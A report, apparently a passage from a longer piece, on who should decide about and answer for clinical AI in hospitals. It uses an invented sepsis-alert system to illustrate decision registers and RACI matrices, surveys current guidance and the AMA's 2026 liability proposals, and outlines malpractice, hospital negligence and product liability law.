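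| Stop a function across the hospital | On-call IT technician | Nursing supervisor on duty | Nobody, if waiting could harm a patient | All wards, sepsis lead |
| Restart a function | IT staff | Sepsis lead | Clinical informatics manager | All wards |
| Use the system on a new ward | Sepsis lead | Chief medical officer | That ward's clinicians | The hospital's board |

One person may be both responsible and accountable, as the physician is in the first row, and several people may share the work. But each row has only one accountable role. If the sepsis lead and the informatics manager were both accountable for the threshold and alerts became less accurate, each could reasonably assume that the other was dealing with it. They might also disagree about where to set the threshold, and neither could settle it.

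According to *Responsible AI by Design*, a set of lecture notes from Dalhousie University, an organization that can't put one name next to a consequential decision has a governance process but no accountability. Bizzi's *Roles and responsibilities (RACI)*, a vendor's guide, attributes most governance failures to the lack of one accountable person, but this is the company's impression and the guide gives no data.

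The rule about one accountable role still lets more than one person act. In the invented hospital, an on-call pharmacist may also stop the order set, but the nursing supervisor answers if nobody stops it when they should have. Restarting is deliberately slower than stopping. The supervisor can switch a function off at 3 a.m. on a suspicion, but the sepsis lead should switch it back on only after somebody has found the cause.

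Naming someone in a matrix also doesn't give them authority they lack. If the sepsis lead has to wait for a budget committee before changing the threshold, the committee is the real owner, and the hospital should list the committee's chair. The matrix doesn't settle who is to blame or who must pay after an injury, since several people may have contributed and courts are not bound by it.

### The register for the sepsis system

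A first draft of the hospital's register might look like this:

| Field | Sepsis alert | Treatment order set | Repeat lactate order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Shows the nurse the patient's risk when the score passes the threshold | Drafts orders for blood cultures, an antibiotic and fluid | Orders one repeat test after a high first result |
| Patients and setting | Adult inpatients on all wards | Adult inpatients on general wards | Adult inpatients on general wards |
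| Authority level | Inform | Prepare for approval | Act |
| Exclusions | Patients receiving comfort care only | No antibiotic to which the patient has a recorded allergy; no prefilled fluid in heart or kidney failure | Patients who have already had one automatic repeat |
| Decision owner | The patient's nurse, for the response | The physician who signs | The sepsis lead, for the protocol |
| Who may override | The patient's nurse or physician | The patient's physician, by editing or rejecting the draft | Any nurse or physician, by canceling the order |
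| Who may stop it | Nursing supervisor on duty | Nursing supervisor or on-call pharmacist | Nursing supervisor or on-call laboratory physician |
| If nobody responds | After 15 minutes, the system messages the specialist sepsis nurse | After 30 minutes, the patient's nurse calls the physician | The test goes ahead |
| Fallback when down | Nurses score vital signs by hand every four hours | Physicians write each order themselves | Physicians order the repeat themselves |
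| Version | Model 4.2, threshold 0.30 | Order template 7 | Fixed rule 2, no model |
| Review date | April 1, 2027 | April 1, 2027 | January 15, 2027 |

The decision owners differ in how close they are to the patient. The nurse at the bedside owns the response to the alert. The physician who owns the signed orders may be elsewhere in the building, and the sepsis lead, who owns the automatic repeat test, may be asleep when it happens. The person who approved the rule behind an automatic order has to answer for that order. That is why the repeat test has the earliest review date even though it can do the least harm.

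Every box in the draft is filled in, but the specialist sepsis nurse works only from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. If an alert arrives at 2 a.m. while the patient's nurse is busy with an emergency in another room, the system waits 15 minutes and then sends its message to a phone in a locked office. For 12 hours a day, no role covers alerts that the patient's nurse can't answer. The committee would probably not have noticed this gap if it had written only "nursing staff will respond promptly".

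The hospital could send unanswered night alerts to the charge nurse, who runs the ward during the shift, and ten minutes later to the on-call physician. Before writing this down, the sepsis lead should ask the charge nurses whether they can do it, since assigning the task to someone without time for it only hides the fact that nobody is available to respond. If no one can take the alerts, the chief medical officer has to provide more staff or accept that the system offers little protection at night. If the officer accepts this, nurses must keep up their usual overnight checks, because patients would be worse off if the ward cut back on them and relied on the alert.

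There is a second gap in the last column. Laboratories normally send a result to the clinician who ordered the test, but no clinician ordered this one. Unless the hospital routes the result to the physician on duty for that patient, a rising lactate level could go unread. Both gaps concern people and schedules, so the developer could not have found them by testing the model.

### When to reopen an entry

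A register is accurate on the day the committee approves it, and some changes should reopen an entry before its review date.

A model update is the most obvious of them, but hospitals don't always know that one has happened. Parker and colleagues report that it can be hard to tell when a developer adds AI to a product the hospital already uses, or when a tool in use has changed significantly. The hospital's contract should therefore require the developer to give notice and describe the change. The informatics manager can then decide whether the old evidence still applies, and should record the new version either way.

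Changing the alert threshold changes the workload on the wards, even if the model stays the same. Suppose the current threshold produces 12 alerts a day and a lower one would produce 30. If each alert takes a nurse 15 minutes, nursing time rises from 3 hours a day to 7.5. The sepsis lead should check whether the people named in the "if nobody responds" field can still cope with the extra work.

Moving the system to a new ward can make several fields wrong at once. On the maternity ward, the repeat order would often follow a high result caused by labor rather than sepsis. The ward may also have different night staff and take vital signs differently.

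A rise in overrides, where physicians reject more of the prefilled orders, is harder to interpret. The patients may have changed, the template may be out of date, or a new group of physicians may prefer another antibiotic. The hospital should decide in advance what override rate will trigger a review, but it needs enough cases for the rate to be meaningful. Suppose physicians usually reject 15% of order sets. In a month with 20 order sets, six or more rejections would happen by chance about one month in 15, even though that is at least double the usual rate. With 200 order sets, a doubling would almost never happen by chance. A small hospital will learn more by reading the six charts than by tracking the rate. A sharp fall in overrides deserves the same attention, since it may mean that physicians have stopped checking.

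The largest change is from recommending to acting, and it affects almost every field in the entry. The decision owner is no longer the clinician who used to accept or reject the recommendation. The step now goes ahead unless someone stops it, so somebody must be able to do that at any hour. The hospital should write a new entry and have the chief medical officer approve it, because editing one word in the old entry would leave the rest of it wrong. Developers sometimes deliver such a change as a new setting in an update, so IT staff need instructions not to switch it on themselves.

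### Existing guidance and standards

The main US guidance on the subject is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, published in 2025 by the Joint Commission, the country's main hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems, patient groups and technology companies. It recommends that each hospital set up a formal governance structure, designate at least one person with technical expertise to lead it, and regularly update the board on how the hospital uses AI and with what results. Hospitals should also identify who monitors their AI tools, and check a tool more often if it informs or drives clinical decisions. The guidance also recommends a channel for developers to report changes that might require an unplanned performance check, and confidential reporting of AI-related safety events to an independent organization.

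These recommendations cover the roles of the technical owner and the executive much better than those of clinicians at the bedside. They don't specify who may override or stop a tool, or what happens to an unanswered alert. The playbooks that CHAI (2026) released on May 27, 2026, after work with more than 100 healthcare organizations, come closer to filling these gaps. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a presentation for health centers in New York, summarizes them. The playbooks cover decision rights, escalation and override paths, and criteria for retiring a tool, and include a sample RACI matrix.

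CHAI also has a risk tool that rates human oversight. The risk is low if an expert always reviews the output before anyone acts on it, medium if the review is optional, and high if no clinician reviews it beforehand. The repeat lactate order would rate as high risk, although one extra blood test does little harm. A hospital therefore has to consider this rating alongside the tool's other ratings, which include the consequences of failure and the time left to intervene.

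Days after the playbooks came out, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* explains that it covers how an organization governs and monitors AI and does not certify any product, so a certified hospital could still be running a poor sepsis model. In *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen noted in December 2025 that the Joint Commission had not made the guidance part of accreditation, which hospitals need to bill insurers. Hospitals therefore had much less reason to follow it than the accreditation rules, although courts may consider such guidance when judging what reasonable care required.

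*To implement health AI, first decide who's accountable* (Justice, 2025) describes the three tiers of governance that the AMA recommends. Clinical executives align AI with the organization's priorities and delegate the work. Advisory councils review technologies and clinical concerns, and specialty areas bring in the front-line staff who will use the tools. In the invented hospital, the chief medical officer would be in the top tier, a council would review each update, and the sepsis lead would work out the alert procedure with ward nurses. The tiers help a hospital decide where to discuss a question, but it still needs the accountable column in the matrix, because a council can deliberate without any member having to answer for the result.

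England has had a formal standard for much longer. DCB0160, which NHS England describes in *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), applies to organizations that deploy, use, maintain or retire health IT systems, and a companion standard, DCB0129, applies to manufacturers. Under DCB0160 an organization appoints a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in risk management, and keeps a hazard log. The log records what could go wrong, the possible causes and effects, the controls and the remaining risk. For the sepsis system, one hazard would be an alert that nobody answers at night, with late treatment as the effect and the call to the charge nurse as the control. The register starts from who decides rather than from what could go wrong, so a hospital can use it and the log to check each other.

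The 2018 version is still in force, but NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health and care bodies need only "have regard to" the current standards. Since July 2025 the law has allowed for a duty to comply, and since February 2026 it has allowed that duty to be extended to IT providers. Future revisions will probably use both powers. NHS England also acknowledges that the current standards don't adequately address the risks of AI. It ran a consultation until September 11, 2026, and plans to publish a response with its proposed approach to revising them.

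### How many hospitals do this, and whether it helps

There is little good data on how many hospitals have such arrangements. CHAI's presentation says that fewer than 30% of health systems have a formal AI governance framework, while 72% use or pilot AI tools, but it gives no source for either figure. The data on testing are firmer. Palmieri and colleagues cite research from January 2025 in which 61% of hospitals using AI had checked its accuracy locally and 44% had checked for bias with their own data. None of these figures shows how many hospitals have written down, for each function, who may override or stop the AI.

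Cost is one reason to expect the number to be low. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and Palmieri and colleagues think that for many hospitals the Joint Commission's guidance may be only an aspiration. They also ask whether thousands of hospitals should each evaluate the same products, when hospitals can rely on state licensing agencies to do much of the vetting of physicians. That is a strong argument for testing models centrally but a weaker one against registers, because no central agency can know who is on duty on a particular ward at 2 a.m. Filling in the table for the sepsis system would take a few meetings, while a proper local validation needs data, statisticians and months of work.

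A more serious objection is that registers will become paperwork. A busy committee can copy an old entry, put "clinical staff" in every ownership field and renew it each year without visiting a ward. Divakaran lists "formalistic compliance" as a risk of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. He argues that failures in healthcare AI come less from missing principles or rules than from institutions that don't put them into practice. If that is right, a register could easily become part of the problem. England's experience supports the concern. It has had standards for some 15 years and has thousands of trained safety officers, yet participants in NHS England's 11 focus groups consistently called the compliance mechanisms insufficient. They still wanted the standards to be mandatory, because they thought voluntary compliance would be worse.

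The English standards contain a partial remedy, the clinical safety case. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* describes it as an explicit argument, backed by evidence, for why a technology is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Under a compliance-based approach, by contrast, an organization shows it followed a technical standard and assumes the system is therefore safe. A register could similarly require a reason for each important entry. An entry such as "The charge nurse answers after 15 minutes" is easy to copy, but it is harder to fake one that also records how many night alerts the charge nurses received last month and how quickly they answered.

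No study appears to have tested whether decision registers or RACI matrices for clinical AI change what clinicians do or reduce harm to patients. NHS England credits its standards with helping organizations find and reduce clinical risks, but its review gives no before-and-after figures. The nearest good evidence is on surgical checklists, and it is mixed. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) found that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after eight hospitals introduced a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) found no significant fall in deaths when hospitals across the province adopted checklists. There is less reason to expect a direct effect from a register, because most clinicians will never open one, whereas surgical teams use a checklist during the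 operation.

The main argument for registers is therefore that hospitals find gaps while writing them. A hospital can check for itself whether an entry is true, for example by sending an unannounced test alert to a ward at 2 a.m. on a Sunday and recording who answers and how long it takes.

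## Who should answer when an AI-assisted decision harms a patient

Under the register, the physician who signs an order set must explain a bad order. The register does not settle whether anyone should blame her if the dose came from the software and the ward was so busy that she had only one minute to check it. A hospital also cannot use its register to impose duties on the developer, whose duties come from the contract and the law.

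There are four main views of who should answer: always the clinician, the clinician and developer jointly, whoever could best have prevented the harm, or the institution that put the AI into use. These views can seem further apart than they are, because "answer" can mean accountability or liability. A medical board, for example, can hold a physician accountable by questioning her and taking away her license, but it can't make her compensate the patient.

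### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias made one of the debate's central arguments in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person could control the machine and foresee what it would do. But a learning machine, Matthias argued, changes its own rules in response to what it encounters in use. Neither its programmers nor its operator can then predict its behavior, so it would be unfair to hold them responsible. Since blaming the machine makes no sense, society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody can fairly answer for some of the harm they do.

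Much clinical AI doesn't learn in use. The invented hospital's sepsis model works the same way until the developer updates it, and its repeat lactate order follows a fixed rule. This answers only part of the argument, because even a fixed model can be unpredictable for a particular patient.

A better reply is that people can foresee a rate of error without foreseeing each error. If a model catches 80% of sepsis cases, the hospital knows that the model will miss one in five, though not which ones. Physicians can't tell which patients will react badly to a new drug either, yet they answer for the decision to prescribe it. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2021) goes further and argues that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that people can extend to new technology.

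Matthias's argument is strongest for an agent that adapts on the ward. Even in that case, somebody decided to use an agent whose behavior nobody could predict, and that person can be asked to justify the decision. They should answer for taking the risk, even if nobody is to blame for a particular error.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human closest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the organizations behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

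One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the valve was closed, and much of the blame fell on them. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions where the automation normally flew the plane.

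Phillips (2026) reports in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* that Medical Protection, a British non-profit that defends clinicians in legal disputes, warns that clinicians may become the "liability sink" for AI. A clinician may face a negligence claim for rejecting good advice from an AI, or for following bad advice despite having little control over how the AI reached it.

Matthias feared that nobody would answer for the harm, and Elish that the wrong person would be blamed. Both can happen after a single injury. A hospital might discipline a nurse for reacting slowly to an alert without investigating why the software had sent her 40 false alerts that week.

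Elish uses a handful of famous accidents to describe a pattern in how people assign blame, but she doesn't show that the nearest human is always the wrong person to hold responsible. A physician who signs an antibiotic order without reading the allergy list has plenty of control. If physicians never answered for such mistakes, they would have less reason to check the list. When the human has too little control, the hospital can sometimes give them more, for example by allowing enough time to check each order. Clinicians may still miss AI errors when they have enough time, and experiments can measure how often.

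### Four answers

In its 2024 guidance, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) took the view that the clinician is always accountable. It treats AI like any other tool for diagnosis or treatment, so the physician must ensure the conclusions are accurate. According to Law360, the FSMB adds that a physician still has responsibilities after rejecting the AI's recommendation. A physician who follows the AI should have a clinical reason, and one who rejects its advice should document why.

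The best argument for holding the physician responsible is that the physician is often the only person who knows both what the AI recommended and how the patient looks. Holding the physician responsible also gives the patient someone to ask for an explanation and prevents physicians from using the AI as an excuse. But medical boards have authority over the people they license and none over software companies, so it is unsurprising that guidance for boards concentrates on physicians. That guidance is not a complete theory of who should answer.

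In *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, published in *Bioethics*, Smith, Birchley and Ives (2024) argue that clinicians and developers should share moral responsibility. They consider it unjust for clinicians to bear all the responsibility for the outcome, because software companies build their products to influence clinicians' decisions. The companies say that the software only informs these decisions and that clinicians make the final one.

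Smith and colleagues distinguish the duties people have before a harm from the blame they deserve after it, and use foreseeability to connect the two. A developer can foresee that a model will do badly on patients who were rare in its training data. A physician usually can't, but can foresee trouble if a patient is outside the group the developer intended the tool for.

This seems fairer, but "shared" leaves open how much each party should bear. The pairing also omits the hospital, which chooses the threshold and decides who responds to alerts. *AI liability*, an opinion piece in Becker's Hospital Review, adds the hospital. Developers would answer for design, training data, performance claims and disclosure of updates. Health systems would answer for choosing the product, testing it locally, fitting it into ward work and training staff. Clinicians would answer for using it appropriately,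 checking its output in proportion to the risk, and documenting when they relied on it or overrode it.

The view that whoever could best have prevented a harm should answer for it comes largely from the economics of accidents. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the party that could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost, because that party then has a reason to avoid the next one. The AMA's criteria for agents (authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm) are consistent with this reasoning.

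In hindsight, the physician nearly always looks like the person who could have prevented the harm most easily, because she only had to spend four more minutes with the patient. But if the system drafts 30 order sets a day, four extra minutes on each adds up to two hours a day, or 730 hours a year. A developer might correct the faulty template in a week. The comparison should therefore be between ways of working, such as checking every draft or fixing the template, not between one check and one repair.

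The idea of holding the institution responsible is older than clinical AI. In 1994, Abraham and Weiler proposed in *Enterprise Medical Liability and the Evolution of the American Health Care System* that hospitals should bear malpractice liability instead of individual physicians. An injured patient would have one party to claim against, and that party controls staffing, equipment and procedures. AI strengthens the argument because the way a hospital implements medical AI is key to its performance, as the Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen says in Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026). California's legislature has moved in this direction with new laws under which hospitals and clinics will answer for AI at the bedside along with developers, according to Pitts and Hennessy (2026) in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws*.

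Cohen also raises the main objection, that some hospitals can't afford to evaluate and monitor AI. A small rural hospital that must answer for a model it can't test may buy nothing, or buy the model anyway and hope it causes no harm. The choice not to buy gives the hospital real control, but doesn't help it find flaws in the training data. Holding the hospital responsible works better if it can recover its costs from the developer when the developer was at fault.

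### The AMA's liability framework and November policy

The AMA published its framework for clinical AI liability on October 29, 2026. It gives physicians, developers and the organizations that deploy AI distinct responsibilities for preventing harm. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the framework's central argument is that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and the patient when so much of its development and deployment is outside their control. This is close to Elish's worry, but the framework also proposes who should answer instead.

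Less than two weeks later, on November 9, the AMA's House of Delegates adopted a policy that fills in much of the division:

- **Physicians** would have protection from liability if an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended. They would also have it if they chose not to use an AI tool, or declined to follow its recommendation.
- **Developers**, along with other vendors and distributors, would be liable when a defective product harms a patient. They would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.
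- **Deployers**, including hospitals and health systems, would be responsible if they required the use of a specific product and its errors caused harm. The same would apply to insurers and health technology vendors that impose a product.

NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* describes the proposed protection for physicians who decline AI advice, and Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, covers the other proposed protections. These are lobbying goals, so none protects physicians until a legislature acts.

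The October framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. These clauses commit one party to covering another's losses. Suppose a hospital has agreed to indemnify a developer, and a court orders the developer to pay $2 million because its faulty template injured a patient. The hospital must then cover the $2 million, even though the court found the developer at fault. A small practice probably lacks the bargaining power to remove such a clause.

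Vendors can also use contracts to limit their responsibility. Physicians Practice (2026) reports that broad disclaimers are standard in AI contracts, and a lawyer interviewed by Medical Economics (2026) says many contracts require a physician to sign off on the AI's recommendations. Bettelheim describes an Alabama case in which the developer of a heart-screening tool escaped liability because its license left final medical decisions to doctors. A physician's signature can therefore shift responsibility to her even if she had no real chance to find the error.

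The AMA is right that a contract shouldn't settle who was at fault, but its November policy might leave some injured patients with nobody to claim against. If the hospital didn't require a model's use and the model misses no more patients than documented, the developer can argue that it wasn't defective, and the physician can argue that she used it as intended. Much would depend on how legislators defined "defective" and "as intended". If the intended use of a draft order includes reading it, a physician who signs it unread hasn't used the product as intended.

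An injured patient could object even where the developer is clearly liable, because the case may be harder to prove. A patient can show that a physician ignored an allergy with a chart and a medical expert, but may need the developer's test data and a statistician to show that a model is defective. The insurance and disclosure that the AMA demands would help with this, but patients would be worse off if physicians were protected before developers took on their duties, or if developers never took them on.

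The AMA represents physicians, who would gain from these changes. Its survey found that physicians' highest regulatory priority was a clear liability framework (HIT Consultant, 2026), and in 2025 it told the federal government that liability concerns made physicians hesitate to adopt AI. It wanted liability apportioned appropriately, but with limits on physicians' share for AI errors. In August 2026, by contrast, its framework with the Digital Medicine Society described physicians as still ultimately responsible for decisions that reflect their patients' goals, according to TechTarget. These positions are compatible only if "responsible" in the framework means something less than liable.

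Other groups also want to limit or shift the burden. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally favor making developers and vendors monitor how AI performs, because it can be hard to find flaws in a "black box". AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current methods of evaluating generative AI devices. It opposes monitoring products already on the market if the burden doesn't depend on their actual risk. Although it is reasonable to object to monitoring every product equally, that objection is weak for a sepsis model, where the risk is high.

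Phillips, writing for a British law firm, gives a more general reply to physicians who want manufacturers to pay regardless of fault. She suggests that lawmakers consider the flexibility of negligence law before assigning all the blame to the manufacturer. Under negligence law, a court can ask what duty each party owed the patient and whether its failure to meet that duty caused the harm. But this requires examining each case in detail, and a patient may not be able to afford the experts.

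On November 12, the AMA and the FSMB released the proceedings of a joint forum, which set out priorities for modernizing oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce (*AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI*, cfelixcpa, 2026). The FSMB had convened a separate workgroup in early October to start drafting recommendations for state boards, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care*, so its 2024 position may change.

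The two organizations could agree on more than their positions suggest. A legislature could limit lawsuits against physicians and still let the boards discipline a physician who signed orders without reading them. The positions would directly conflict if the AMA's protection covered physicians who rejected an AI's advice carelessly as well as those who rejected it reasonably.

### Four failures of the sepsis system

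The positions are easier to compare on particular failures. The table shows whom each would hold responsible in four cases from the invented hospital.

| Failure | Clinician always answers | Clinician and developer share | Best preventer answers | Institution answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician signs a wrong draft order | Physician | Both | Physician, if she could see the error | Hospital |
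| Physician rejects a correct draft | Physician | Mostly the physician | Physician, if she had good reason to trust the draft | Hospital |
| High threshold prevents an alert | No clear answer | No clear answer | Sepsis lead, for the hospital | Hospital |
| Faulty update causes automatic orders | No clear answer | Developer | Developer, or the hospital if a simple test would have found the fault | Hospital |

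A physician may accept a wrong recommendation. For example, the software prefills an order for two liters of fluid for a patient with heart failure, because the diagnosis is in a typed note and not in the coded list. The physician signs the order, and fluid fills the patient's lungs. The physician controlled the order and could have prevented the harm by editing it, but whether she knew enough to do so depends on the details. If the patient's legs were swollen and the note was on the first page of the chart, it is fair to hold the physician accountable. It is much less fair if another hospital's records were missing and the patient was too confused to give a history.

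The hospital should explain itself in both versions, because whoever wrote the exclusion for heart failure should have told physicians about this limit. The developer is responsible if it overstated the exclusion's reliability. The AMA raises a similar case, in which AI makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis and the physician can't verify the inputs. The AMA's argument is convincing for that case, but it shouldn't extend to the physician who had the note in front of her.

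Suppose an AI system correctly recommends an antibiotic for a patient with a fever. The physician thinks the cause is a virus and rejects the recommendation, and the patient develops septic shock. The software worked properly, so there is little reason for the developer to share the blame. The physician made the decision, and the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) would expect her to justify it.

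Reviewers find it harder to judge what she knew at the time, because they now know that the AI was right. Her doubts were reasonable if only one in eight of the system's previous warnings had been correct, but not if she had been shown strong local evidence of its accuracy and didn't examine the patient. A law that stopped courts from treating disagreement with AI as proof of negligence would protect her in the first case but not in the second. The AMA's policy would be easier to defend if it were limited to that.

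A patient's score peaks at 0.27, just below the hospital's threshold of 0.30, so no alert appears and treatment starts six hours late. The nurse had no recommendation to accept or reject. She still answers for her ordinary observations, and if the patient was visibly deteriorating, she should have called a physician even without an alert. But she did not choose the threshold or know how close the score had come to it.

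The sepsis lead had the most control and probably the most knowledge. The threshold may still have been right, since a lower one would have taken up more of the nurses' time. The sepsis lead should be able to show how many cases the hospital expected to miss, why it accepted that number and whether anyone later counted the actual misses. The developer is responsible if it gave the hospital misleading figures for that choice.

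The Epic Sepsis Model is a real example of this. Wong and colleagues compared the model's scores with whether patients developed sepsis in 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. They used an alert threshold of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended. Sepsis developed in 2,552 hospitalizations, or 7%.

At that threshold the model caught only 33% of the sepsis cases, yet it would have produced alerts in 18% of all hospitalizations. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so clinicians would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if each patient triggered only one alert. The model flagged just 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics promptly, the group an alert could have helped most.

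Epic objected that the study didn't reflect the tuning that hospitals are supposed to do before using the model. If that is right, the hospital bears more of the responsibility for a miss. But tuning the threshold could not have reduced both the missed cases and the false alerts. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) points out that the FDA had not cleared the model, so checking it fell to hospitals.

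Later studies of the model had mixed results. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomized trial with about 600 emergency patients in Cleveland, in which Epic's early warning also went to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warning and 3.0 hours without it. The trial was too small to show whether this saved lives, but it suggests that a weak model can be useful if someone has the job of responding to it. Kamran and colleagues (2024) returned to Michigan's data and found that, on scores from before clinicians had ordered a blood culture, the model was about as good as chance at telling who had sepsis. Much of its apparent accuracy seems to have come from signs in the record that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

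Ross reported in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* that Epic released a new version of its sepsis algorithm in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use. The older results don't show how well that version performs. The change also affects who should answer when the model misses a case without an alert, because a hospital that trains the model on its own records is partly its developer. The hospital has more control over such misses and a weaker excuse for not knowing about them.

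Suppose a developer's update accidentally removes the limit of one automatic repeat test per patient. The system starts ordering a lactate test every two hours, and after four days a patient who was already anemic has lost enough blood to need a transfusion. No clinician ordered any of the tests. Holding the treating physician responsible for the first test would make her a crumple zone in Elish's sense. By the tenth test, a nurse or physician could reasonably have noticed and canceled the next one, so the ward's share of the responsibility grows with time.

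The responsibility gap doesn't arise here, because the repeat order follows a fixed rule and an engineer can find out what changed. The developer controlled the update and could have tested it. The informatics manager could also have helped prevent the harm if running the new version on one fictional patient would have exposed the fault. The sepsis lead owns the protocol in the register and must explain what happened, but approved one repeat test, not twelve a day. That explanation may clear the sepsis lead of blame altogether.

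The institutional position works best for the patient in this case because the hospital can compensate her without first proving which line of code was wrong. The hospital can then try to recover the money from the developer, though its success may depend on an indemnification clause in the purchase contract.

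## How courts and statutes assign liability today

In the United States, an injured patient can seek compensation from the clinician for malpractice, from the hospital for negligence, or from the developer for a defective product. A lawyer will often pursue all three, because the patient rarely knows at first whose mistake it was. Each claim requires different proof, and the one against the developer is usually the hardest to win when the product is software. The European Union has rewritten its law to make such claims easier, while US judges are still adapting rules that were developed for surgeons, hospitals and machinery.

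### Malpractice by the clinician

To win a malpractice case, a patient must prove that the clinician owed them a duty of care, that the clinician's conduct fell below the standard of care, and that this caused an injury. The standard of care is roughly what competent clinicians in the same specialty would have done, and each side usually calls expert witnesses to say what that was.

The physician who signs the software's order for two liters of fluid for a patient with heart failure clearly owes the patient a duty, so the dispute would be about whether a competent physician would have found the heart failure in the typed note before signing. She can't defend herself just by pointing out that software drafted the order. Maliha, Gerke and colleagues (2021) write that physicians must apply the standard of care independently, whatever an algorithm recommends.

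There was little case law on medical AI when they wrote, so they reasoned from older cases. Courts had allowed claims against practitioners who relied on an intake form that didn't ask for a complete history, which is similar to relying on software that can't read typed notes. Courts had also been reluctant to let physicians offset their liability when a drug company gave inadequate warnings, and many would not excuse malpractice on the grounds that a technician or manufacturer had also erred. These cases suggest that a physician will often be liable for an AI error she could have caught.

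A claim can fail on causation even when the clinician was careless, especially in sepsis, which kills many patients who receive good care. Suppose prompt treatment would have given a patient a 40% chance of survival, and a six-hour delay cut it to 20%. Under the traditional rule, the patient's family recovers nothing if he dies, because he would probably have died even with prompt treatment. Some states let the family claim for the lost chance instead.

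### Negligence by the hospital

A hospital can be liable for someone else's negligence or for its own. Under vicarious liability, it pays for its employees' mistakes even if it did nothing wrong itself. Some courts extend this to physicians who are not employees. Maliha and colleagues give the example of an emergency physician who misreads the output of a sepsis algorithm. A court could hold the hospital liable because emergency patients choose a hospital, if they choose at all, rather than a particular physician.

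A hospital is directly negligent if it fails in its own duties, such as providing safe equipment and training staff to use it. It can also be liable for failing to vet a physician properly, and some legal experts think courts could apply the same reasoning to AI. Maliha and colleagues describe a blood pressure algorithm trained on young, healthy people. Guidelines often recommend a higher treatment threshold for older adults, so a health system with mostly older patients could be liable if it used the algorithm unchanged and someone was hurt.

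When an AI tool misses a case without alerting anyone, no clinician has a recommendation to accept or reject, so the most natural claim is direct negligence against the hospital. If a patient's score stays just under the alert threshold, the patient would have to show that a reasonable hospital would have chosen a different threshold or kept another check in place. In a teaching case from Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a tool called VitalSign scans 60 factors in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse if the risk of sepsis is 25% or higher. Before the hospital had VitalSign, nurses screened every patient at the start of each shift using observation and a simpler calculator. If a hospital drops such a routine when it adopts an AI tool, a patient's lawyer can ask whether the old method would have caught the case.

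The decision register could help either side in such a lawsuit. The hospital could use a recorded reason for the threshold to show that it had weighed missed cases against false alarms. If the patient's lawyer could obtain the register, a recorded gap in night cover that nobody fixed would show that the hospital knew about the danger. The hospital should still record the gap, because leaving it out doesn't make the patient any safer.

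### Why software fits product liability poorly

Product liability covers defects in a product's manufacture, design, or warnings. If an antibiotic pump runs too fast because of a badly made part, the patient has to show only that the part was defective and caused the injury, not that the manufacturer was careless.

Product liability is harder to apply to software, partly because courts may not consider software a product. The rules developed around tangible goods, and judges have been reluctant to extend them. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, cite a non-medical case in which a court dismissed design-defect claims, reasoning that algorithms aren't products and that liability might infringe free speech. Judges' reluctance may be weakening. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed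 against Character.AI, a chatbot company. The parties later agreed to settle, so no higher court ruled on the point.

The patient must also identify the defect by showing how and why the software made the error. In most states, a design claim also requires the patient to show that there was a reasonable, safer alternative. That is manageable for a pump that lacked a shut-off valve, but much harder for a risk model, which can miss a patient without having any obvious fault. The patient would probably need the developer's own data to show that a better model was feasible.

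Under a doctrine called preemption, federal law also blocks patients from bringing certain claims in state court about devices the FDA has reviewed. The Supreme Court applied preemption in 2008 to devices that had gone through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. Most AI devices reach the market through a lighter review based on similarity to an older device, and preemption is usually a weaker defense for those.

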